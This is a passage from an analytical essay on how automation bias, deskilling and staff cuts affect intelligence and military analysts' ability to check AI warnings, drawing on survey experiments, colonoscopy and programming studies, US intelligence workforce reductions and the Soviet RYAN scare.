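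The Navy's own history makes it harder to say that the machine was right and the crew wrong. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending. But the Aegis computer had matched the airliner to a track number from another ship, USS Sides, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was the aircraft descending. The radar data on the airliner were correct, but the change of label led the crew to give the captain the wrong aircraft's movements.

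The Vincennes is the standard example of a crew that trusted its machine too little, but in the same incident an officer on another ship deferred to that machine. The captain of the Sides, whose own radar showed the contact climbing steadily, correctly judged that it was a civilian airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes a better picture than his. Nobody can know whether his message would have saved the airliner.

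### The nine-country experiment

Accidents like these are rare and complicated, so they can't show how often people follow bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.

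Participants first gave an answer, and in most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. It randomized whether the advice was right or wrong.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates the adviser's influence. Random advice on a question with two possible answers will match a person's first choice about half the time, which gives them little reason to change it. So people probably gave way nearly half the time when the adviser disagreed with them.

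How readily participants deferred to the AI depended on their background in AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. That chance peaked at 25% in the middle of the index and fell to 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

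The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a low rate among people with the most AI background could reflect either good judgment or stubbornness. Results from participants who had done badly during practice suggest good judgment. Among them, those with little background in AI used the algorithm's advice well about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time.

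Participants' confidence in their own ability also mattered. Those who had got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Skilled analysts may therefore be better than novices at resisting bad advice, but slower to accept good advice.

### How West Point cadets compared

Kahn and Horowitz, with Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

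Automation bias was measured using only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could identify the aircraft in those rounds from the picture alone. The first three rows below give the published counts. The fourth is calculated by assuming that the advice was wrong in exactly half the rounds.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
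| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Changed to a wrong answer, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Researchers' adjusted estimate of that share | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they exclude rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. Because the cadets made so few errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

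Kahn and colleagues count every unchanged answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion seems too strong. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, so 229 unchanged answers would mean that they rejected it 89% of the time. But they had got 77% of their practice rounds right, so most of them had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

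The cadets resisted wrong advice often enough that a human check like theirs would keep most of its value. If their first answers were right as often as their practice answers, they gave up a correct answer about a tenth of the time when the AI contradicted it. For the public, whose practice score was 52%, the share was about a third. Both figures are probably a little low, because the real rounds were harder than practice. In the first section's invented example of an attack warning, agreement from analysts who never copied the AI raised the probability of attack to 78%. Their agreement would still raise it to 72% if they copied the AI a tenth of the time, and to about 63% if they copied it a third of the time.

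It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they can't prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors once they accounted for who was a cadet. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, although the task did not change.

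The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. In the experiment, that adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the cadets who relied on the label gained nothing from it. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, and testing is a good reason to trust a system outside the laboratory. But a real system that passed its tests and later failed could mislead the cadets in the same way.

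### What Israeli soldiers did with a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, comes closer to real military work. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting, then ran two experiments on combat decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

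Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky thinks scholars have repeated the fear of rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming accepted wisdom without evidence, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

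The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically believe a machine over a person, but it doesn't settle whether they trust the machine too much. Automation bias depends on how accurate the system is, which a comparison with human sources can't establish. For example, someone who approves 80% of strikes based on human intelligence and 70% of those based on AI is warier of the AI, but still trusts it too much if only half of its targets are sound.

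When participants received more detailed information, the gap between human and AI intelligence disappeared. According to the abstract, explanations also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. Explanations help if the AI is right and people can use them to check it, but they can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The West Point paper cites research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

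There is less evidence on intelligence staff. Hood (2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports an experiment in which experienced professionals did mental tasks more accurately when AI agents explained their recommendations better. But self-rated experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms, while self-rated non-experts accepted recommendations more readily when the AI presented them differently each time. Senior analysts in an agency could therefore ignore useful advice while junior analysts accept too much of it.

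### What short experiments leave out

In the aircraft experiments, participants always committed to an answer before they saw any advice, so they had a judgment of their own to defend. This may partly explain the cadets' low error rate, and an agency that shows its analysts the AI's answer first shouldn't expect to match that rate. Intelligence analysts increasingly start from an item that software has already selected and labelled, so they may never form a first opinion of their own.

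Participants also had no time to get used to the AI. They saw at most ten pieces of advice, in a survey that took the typical cadet 12 minutes, and the advice was no better than a coin toss. Automation bias seems to grow when people work with a system that is nearly always right, and these experiments could not reproduce that. Horowitz (2026) expects that growing knowledge and experience may make automation bias less likely, but Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that experience could also have the opposite effect. An analyst who learns how AI systems fail may become more careful, while one who has only seen a particular system succeed 500 times may stop checking its advice. Both have experience with AI, and only a study lasting months could separate the two effects.

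The experiment also leaves out omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't alert them. Participants always had an aircraft in front of them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test what happens when a system gives no alert. If an AI reports nothing unusual about an enemy's missile brigades, an analyst has no recommendation to reject and would have to decide to check the brigades without being prompted. We can infer little about omission errors from people's resistance to bad recommendations, because even someone who distrusts every alert may feel reassured when none comes.

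The West Point figures also come only from rounds in which participants could see the right answer. The researchers left the harder rounds, in which one identifying feature was completely hidden, out of their test because participants could not check the advice. Strategic warning is more like the harder rounds because it depends on the intentions of an enemy's leaders. People who are good at rejecting advice they can see is wrong may still follow wrong advice when the evidence is ambiguous.

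Studies of senior officers come closer to strategic decisions, though they measure attitudes rather than behavior. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who were asked about hypothetical AI systems with varying features. The officers trusted an AI more for strategic decisions if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if humans kept some control over it, and if it was subject to international oversight. This selectivity counts against the claim that officers defer to machines uncritically. But officers who answer a survey carefully could still behave differently during a reported missile attack.

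Finally, the adviser in the aircraft experiments gave only a verdict and a line about its testing, and could not respond to doubts. A current language model can answer an analyst's objection, produce further evidence and rewrite its case for a different reader. Such a conversation might help the analyst find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, but it might also persuade the analyst to drop a sound objection. This gap in the evidence matters because, in the Israeli study, more detail was enough to remove the soldiers' extra caution towards AI.

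### How a military can depend on a system its officers distrust

Officers often use equipment because their orders require it. Lushenko (2023) notes in the title of an earlier article that "US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies that they ...". An officer may privately doubt a system and still approve its use because it is the authorized system, a commander wants it used, or nothing else will produce an answer in time.

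If standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, it can be misleading to explain a mistake by the psychology of the person at the screen. The fault then lies with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, as Kahn and colleagues point out in the West Point paper. This is partly true of the Patriot shootdowns, where Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and training consisted largely of rote drills. Choosing more sceptical operators would not have changed the guidance or the training.

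Sheer volume can have a similar effect. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI that generates 50 a day. Suppose that reviewers approve 90% of the human team's targets but only half of the AI's, because they are wary of it. In a year they would approve 90 targets from the human team and 9,125 from the AI, so about 99% of the approved targets would come from the source they trusted less. An experiment on these reviewers would correctly show algorithm aversion, but the campaign would still depend almost entirely on the AI.

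This may help to explain why the Israeli experiment seems to differ so much from some reports about the war in Gaza. CIGI's *AI at War* describes an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. According to the investigation, officers often approved its suggestions in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10%. But Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions within seconds are probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The legal journal JUSTICE describes military procedures that require several steps to confirm that a target is military. If commanders did set the acceptable level of confidence, a reviewer's personal opinion of the software may have made little difference to which targets were approved.

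Commanders also influence what their staff are willing to say about a system. Lushenko notes that leaders set the norms by which subordinates adopt AI, and that some users decide how much to trust it by watching how other people treat it. Analysts who see their commander repeat the AI's assessments may start repeating them too, even if they have doubts. Each may then take the others' behaviour as a sign that the system is reliable, and outsiders could also mistake this behaviour for real agreement.

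Horowitz argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a nuclear attack and allow them to retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike has more reason to automate, because it may have only minutes to respond. Even officers as sceptical as the Israeli soldiers could then end up working with a system designed to act before they have finished checking.

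Scepticism also helps little when an analyst has no other source of information. Suppose an AI warns of an attack within six hours and the duty analyst distrusts it. If she can get raw satellite images and knows how to read them, her distrust will lead her to check them. If every report on her desk has passed through the same AI, she can tell the president that she doubts the warning, but not whether an attack is coming. The president may act on the warning anyway, because it is the only estimate available.

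## How do analysts and agencies lose the ability to work without AI?

An agency can unintentionally lose the people and skills it needs to check an AI's warning. One cause is deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or never learn it, because a machine does the work. Skilled staff may also leave for reasons unrelated to AI, and the agency may then use AI to replace them.

### Three kinds of loss

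Experienced analysts can get out of practice. Someone who spent 20 years reading radar images, and then a year approving labels from software, probably still knows what a missile launcher looks like but may search a raw image less carefully. A newcomer who has always had the labels may never have learned to find a launcher without them, and would then need basic training rather than a refresher course. Other abilities belong more to the agency than to any one analyst. They depend on posts devoted to a particular country, files that somebody knows how to use, speakers of rare languages, and contacts in allied services.

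| Loss | How quickly it can happen | How long recovery might take |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced analysts get out of practice | Weeks or months for careful habits, years for deeper knowledge | Weeks or months of regular practice |
| Newcomers never learn | From their first assignment, though the effect on the agency builds up over 5 to 10 years | Full training, perhaps three years |
| The agency loses posts, files, languages and contacts | A day if it closes an office, a few years if it stops replacing people | Several years, and perhaps a decade for trusted contacts |

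These times are rough estimates. The best measurements of experienced people getting out of practice come from medicine, and they disagree.

The failure to train newcomers may go unnoticed the longest. Suppose an agency has 100 image analysts who all learned their work before AI. Each year a tenth of its analysts leave, and the agency replaces them with people who have only ever worked with AI. After seven years it still has 100 analysts, so the loss doesn't show in its headcount, but only 48 learned to read images without AI.

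### What happened to doctors who used AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen, much as Maven marks vehicles for an image analyst. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the software was on some days and off on others, so the same doctors regularly worked both with and without it.

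The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months afterwards, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

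AI may not have caused the whole fall in detection rates. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also saw the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

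*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among doctors in Norway who stopped using AI software. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the software, with it, and after its removal. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations in the first phase and 30.0% in the last. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

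The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a small loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the software was removed could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The odds fell by about 31% in the Polish study, a larger drop than that range includes, although the two teams counted different kinds of growth. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and described it as an early signal.

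Both results could be right. In Norway, the doctors knew the software was gone and nothing would catch a growth they missed. In Poland, the software was available on some days and not others, so the doctors may have got used to its help and relaxed even when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI can make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. Three months is also a short time for doctors with 28 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. If the Polish doctors mainly lost the habit of looking carefully, they could probably regain it quickly.

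That would be fairly good news for an intelligence agency with time to prepare. But if an agency's AI failed on the first night of a war, its analysts would have to start work without that preparation, in the same state as the Polish doctors on a day without the software.

### What learners miss when AI does the work

Newcomers have more to lose from AI help because they have no earlier skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers, most of them experienced, who had to learn a software library they had never used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that could write correct code for both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

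The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. According to the summary from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without the assistant had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library worked.

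How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups, four of which appear below.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
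| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have chosen better methods. But the completion times help explain why an agency could adopt the worst habits. Programmers who had the AI write everything finished 2.5 minutes sooner than those who asked about concepts, and both groups handed in finished work. A supervisor under pressure would see the time saved immediately but would discover the missing knowledge only when something went wrong.

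The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens over a year of training. It also used an older chat assistant that responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked.

Medical evidence on learners is more encouraging. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found growths in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last rates were about the same, which suggests that using the software did little to improve these doctors' own skills but did not harm them. This evidence is weak because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*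 (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally and reported that the AI-trained group later performed better, but it studied only six doctors.

### How much of this applies to intelligence analysts

None of these studies involved intelligence analysts, and there is little direct evidence on them. The colonoscopy results probably apply best to analysts who search images or video, because they do a similar task with similar software. The programming experiment is closer to the work of an analyst learning how an unfamiliar army organises its supplies, since both the programmer and the analyst build understanding by making mistakes and finding out why.

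Analysts may find it harder than doctors or programmers do to notice that their skills have declined, because they often never learn whether a judgment was right. But analysts usually have colleagues who review their work and who may remember skills that one analyst has forgotten.

Analysts would still be useful after a loss as large as the one in Poland. In the first section's invented example, their agreement raised the probability of attack from 50% to 78%. If they lost a fifth of their ability to recognise real attacks, they would agree with about 55% of true alarms instead of 70%, and their agreement would still raise the probability to 73%. But if newcomers who had never learned the work were equally likely to agree with true and false alarms, their agreement would leave the probability at 50%, however hard they tried to judge for themselves.

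Some in the US intelligence community worry that AI will replace the conversations through which junior analysts learn. Traditionally, a new analyst writes a draft, and a senior colleague asks why she ruled out another explanation and sends her back to the evidence. This teaches her how to approach a problem and when to distrust a neat answer. If an AI gives her a polished draft in a minute, she has less reason to ask for help, and her colleague sees fewer of the mistakes that would show what she still needs to learn.

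AI can also influence an analyst before she has written anything by suggesting how to frame the question and which explanations to consider. It may steer many analysts towards the same mainstream interpretation, leaving fewer people to argue for an unlikely one. An overworked analyst may accept a fluent draft without questioning it. Her job then changes from working out what the evidence means to deciding whether the AI's version is good enough.

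In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a similar argument about digital systems in general. Edmondson thinks platforms that reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. These pressures are hard to measure because they rarely cause an immediate error. The argument about mentoring is plausible for the same reasons as the programming results, but it needs testing. A good mentor could also use AI drafts to teach, for example by asking a junior analyst to find the weakest claim in each one.

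### The CIA's AI coworkers

Analysts learn by drafting key judgments, and the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" will help with that task, although its deputy director, Michael Ellis, has promised that they won't do the thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency plans to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years. The agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Defense One reports that Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

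Semafor describes the CIA's first AI-generated intelligence report as written without human involvement, whereas Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. The difference matters for whether analysts keep their skills, because an analyst who chooses the question and checks the sources still practises part of the work.

Ellis's promise may be easier to keep for senior analysts than for junior ones. An analyst who has followed an army for 15 years can form her own view and then let software tidy the prose. A newcomer often discovers that two pieces of evidence conflict by writing a key judgment. If the AI coworker drafts it for her, she may skip that thinking, even though the CIA never intended the software to replace it. She would probably learn more by writing the judgment herself and using the software to ask questions.

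The CIA's leaders believe that moving slowly also has risks. "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realises it. This is a serious objection to keeping the old methods unchanged, since analysts who work unaided but answer too late provide no check either.

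An agency can lose access to an AI model for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after a dispute over the company's limits on their use. Ellis did not name Anthropic but said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" restrict it and wanted several suppliers. Having several would help the agency keep working if it lost one model, but analysts who switched from one supplier's AI to another's would still get no practice working without AI.

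### The US staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

US intelligence agencies have been losing staff while adopting AI tools. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies, has made some of the deepest cuts. It had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 when its director, Tulsi Gabbard, left in mid-June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reported in July that the office was down to little more than half its original size.

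On 26 July the acting director, Bill Pulte, said that ODNI had finished a fourth round of layoffs, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Two days later he announced a fifth but did not disclose how many people it affected, according to *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The exact size of the workforce is classified. If the 30% reduction in the headline applied to the roughly 1,100 staff left before these rounds, fewer than 800 would have remained. If it covered all the cuts since Gabbard's departure, about 900 would have remained.

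The losses include staff of the National Intelligence Council, the part of ODNI that compares the agencies' judgments and writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. About 20 people have left the council, including senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that at least 21 career staff were dismissed. Curlee and Feinberg also describe how Gabbard had the council's chair escorted out in 2025, after he refused to rethink an assessment, about a Venezuelan gang, that undercut the administration's case in court.

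Other agencies planned smaller reductions. The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles* reported an order to cut 8% of the National Security Agency's civilian workforce and an estimated 1,200 positions at the CIA. The CIA cut would be about 6% of its staff, which the journalist Tim Weiner puts at about 20,000. One source told The Record that the National Security Agency was focusing on senior people near the end of their careers, to keep more of its recent hires. That protects the recent hires' jobs, but it removes the people best able to teach them, as well as many of those who learned the work before AI.

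The published reasons for these cuts were size and politics, not AI. Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials say ODNI has grown far beyond what lawmakers intended. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed capping it at 650 full-time employees. Trump has accused a "deep state" of national security officials of working against him, and Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that he and Gabbard had discussed closing the office. The National Security Agency's cut was part of a wider reduction in defence spending.

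The ODNI figures also overstate how much skill the country has lost. Many of the office's staff were on loan from other agencies and have gone back to them. In one early round, 6 people lost their jobs and 45 returned to their home agencies, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*. An expert on Russia who returns to the CIA can still read Russian documents. Senior Democrats also accepted that ODNI could responsibly make some cuts, but they warned that large ones could endanger its mission.

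The cuts could still make the United States more dependent on AI. When half as many people cover the same countries, their managers have a stronger reason to accept AI drafts, and reviewers have less time for each draft. A smaller National Intelligence Council is less able to notice that two agencies disagree. If several agencies adopt the same model, the council might not notice that they agree only because they all used it.

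An agency also loses separate evidence when it loses an ally's reporting, even if all of its own analysts stay. The allied service may have human sources and intercepts that the faction's own AI never processed. In Michigan Public's *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, Weiner says the CIA cannot cover the whole world by itself and needs help from services such as the British, Dutch and Saudi ones. He thinks this help has become much harder to get as Trump has antagonised allies.

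Some of this may be reversible. Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August 2026, wants to return ODNI to its traditional work, including coordinating the agencies. But Palmer (2026) reports in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* that he has also fired several officials and reassigned others. Even a director who wanted to rebuild the analytic staff would need years.

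### Why a hiring freeze has lasting effects

Rebuilding takes so long because experienced analysts keep leaving while new ones train. Suppose an agency has 1,000 experienced analysts, a fifth of those remaining leave each year, and it replaces none of them. After three years, 512 are left. The agency then starts hiring again, but new analysts need three years of training, and only 262 of the experienced analysts remain when the first recruits are ready.

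| Years since hiring stopped | Experienced analysts | Work per analyst, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 800 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 640 | 1.6 times |
| 3 (hiring restarts) | 512 | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 410 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 328 | 3.1 times |
| 6 (just before the first recruits are ready) | 262 | 3.8 times |

A fifth a year is a high rate, but ODNI shrank faster. Its staff fell from 2,000 to 1,300 in about 17 months, or by roughly a quarter a year.

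Suppose the agency now hires 200 people a year, enough to replace departures if it were at full strength. The first class to finish training brings the number of experienced analysts to 462. If every recruit finishes training and a fifth of experienced analysts still leave each year, the number does not get back above 900 until year 14, so a three-year freeze would leave the agency short of experienced analysts for more than a decade. It could recover sooner by hiring more people, but experienced analysts would have to train them. Just before the first class finishes, the agency already has 600 trainees and only 262 experienced analysts, or 2.3 trainees for each, compared with 0.6 at full strength.

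The example assumes that nobody was in training when hiring stopped. If three full classes had been in training, they would keep the number of experienced analysts at 1,000 for the first three years, before it fell to 512 by year six. The loss would be smaller than in the example, but it would start only after hiring had resumed, and leaders could easily conclude in the meantime that the freeze had done no harm.

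AI could hide the shortage in a similar way. If it let each analyst do twice as much, 512 people could produce as many reports as 1,000 did before, and the freeze would look like a success. But if the agency stopped trusting the AI, those 512 people could do only about half of the work without it. They would have to choose which countries to stop watching, probably during the crisis that made the agency doubt the AI.

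### What war adds

War can speed up all of these losses. An agency that suddenly needs more people to follow one enemy will transfer analysts from other desks. An expert on Latin America who moves to a Middle East desk may not know the languages, the commanders or the normal pattern of exercises, so she will need AI for much of what her new colleagues already know. Her old desk may also rely more on AI to cover her absence.

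Exhausted analysts may copy the AI's conclusions more often, and more of them may quit. Training is easy to suspend because the instructors are experienced analysts whom commanders want back at their desks. An agency may cancel exercises that analysts do without AI, since nobody will notice the loss that week.

These effects add up in the staffing example. If war breaks out in year four and the agency suspends training for a year, the first recruits are not ready until year seven, when 210 experienced analysts remain. If exhaustion also raises the share of analysts who leave each year from 20% to 30% once the war starts, only about 140 remain.

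War can also build skills. It may bring in volunteers, lead people to postpone retirement and give analysts far more practice than they get in peacetime. John Sipher, a former CIA officer, told NPR that the agency's officers had not trained to track terrorists before the September 2001 attacks. They learned by doing it and developed new technology, although it took them nearly ten years to find Osama bin Laden.

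Analysts in a future war may not learn the same way. If AI finds the patterns and writes the first assessment, they could spend years on a conflict and get little practice at either task. The agency would have many veterans after the war, but some might never have assessed the enemy without AI.

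## What happened to human checks in past wars and crises?

Analysts who can work without AI protect a faction only if their findings change what its leaders do. The Soviet Union in the early 1980s, Israel in 2023 and the United States in 2026 all had people or records that contradicted a mistaken picture of the enemy, and each time the mistake went uncorrected. The technology involved was a simple computer model, a border full of sensors and a target database from the 1980s, and none of the cases shows an AI deceiving its users. They are therefore better evidence of how organisations treat human checks than of how an AI might behave.

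### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB and its military counterpart, the GRU, then began a worldwide effort to detect the preparations early, called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, links the fear behind RYAN partly to the German surprise attack of 1941.

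Moscow sent its officers abroad lists of signs to look for. Officers in London had to count lit windows and parked cars at government buildings. They also had to watch the price paid to blood donors, since a government that expected casualties would want more blood. Moscow apparently did not know that British donors are unpaid. A list from November 1984 survives in the files of the East German security service and contains 292 indicators.

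With a list this long, some alarming signs will appear in any month. Suppose each sign has a 2% chance of appearing in an ordinary month and a 4% chance if an attack is coming. About 6 of the 292 signs will appear in an ordinary month. Each is twice as likely before an attack, so someone who hears only about those six would multiply the odds of attack by 64. But 286 signs did not appear, and each absence lowers the odds slightly. Counting all 292 signs, the odds fall to less than a fifth of their starting value. These figures are invented, and real signs would not be independent of one another, but the bias is real. If officers must report every sign of an attack and have no reason to report the missing ones, an ordinary month can look like preparation for war.

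The officers abroad had the evidence to correct this, because they lived in Western capitals, read the newspapers and talked to officials. One of them, Oleg Gordievsky, was a senior KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. In *KGB*, Andrew and Gordievsky (1990) describe colleagues of his who doubted that an attack was coming but would not risk their careers by contradicting Moscow. They sent in alarming details they did not believe, and Moscow took alarm and asked for more, which the book calls a "vicious circle". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he considered the whole exercise a waste of time, but he carried out his part anyway.

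Wolf's service also had a spy, Rainer Rupp, inside NATO headquarters. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Rupp later said that his handlers wanted to know whether NATO was about to attack, and that he reported it was not. Few intelligence services get a better outside check than that. How much weight Moscow gave his reports is uncertain, but RYAN went on for years afterwards.

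RYAN also had a computer model that the KGB built to compare Soviet and American power. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board declassified in 2015, describes a database of some 40,000 weighted items covering military, economic and political strength. The model set American power at 100. Soviet specialists thought their country would be safe with a score of at least 60, but by 1984 the model gave it about 45.

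The KGB supplied the model's data and chose its weights, so the output depended on the beliefs of the people it was supposed to inform and could not serve as an independent second opinion. The model also measured relative strength, which was the wrong measure for a warning. A score of 45 meant that one country was weaker than another, but the stronger country might still have no intention of attacking. Even so, an official who already feared an attack could cite the score as support, and the officers counting windows in London had no way to challenge a figure based on 40,000 weighted items.

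Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The advisory board noted that Soviet nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland had gone on higher alert during Able Archer, and concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". An American intelligence estimate of May 1984, however, had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) draws on Eastern European archives and argues that RYAN was still far from a working system in 1983, that Soviet-bloc intelligence recognised Able Archer as an exercise, and that nobody came near to launching a pre-emptive strike.

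Miles's argument is strong on what the allied services knew, but the most important Soviet records remain closed, and Eastern European officials did not necessarily know what the top Soviet leaders believed. If Miles is right, RYAN is a milder case than its reputation suggests. Officers still sent reports they did not believe, but Soviet leaders would have had enough other information, or good enough judgment, not to act on them.

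Gordievsky told the British about RYAN and the doubts of the KGB's London office, and the British told the Americans. His reports helped persuade President Reagan that the Soviet fear might be genuine, though American analysts had tended to dismiss it as propaganda. What he knew did not change minds in Moscow, where sharing it would have ended his career.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

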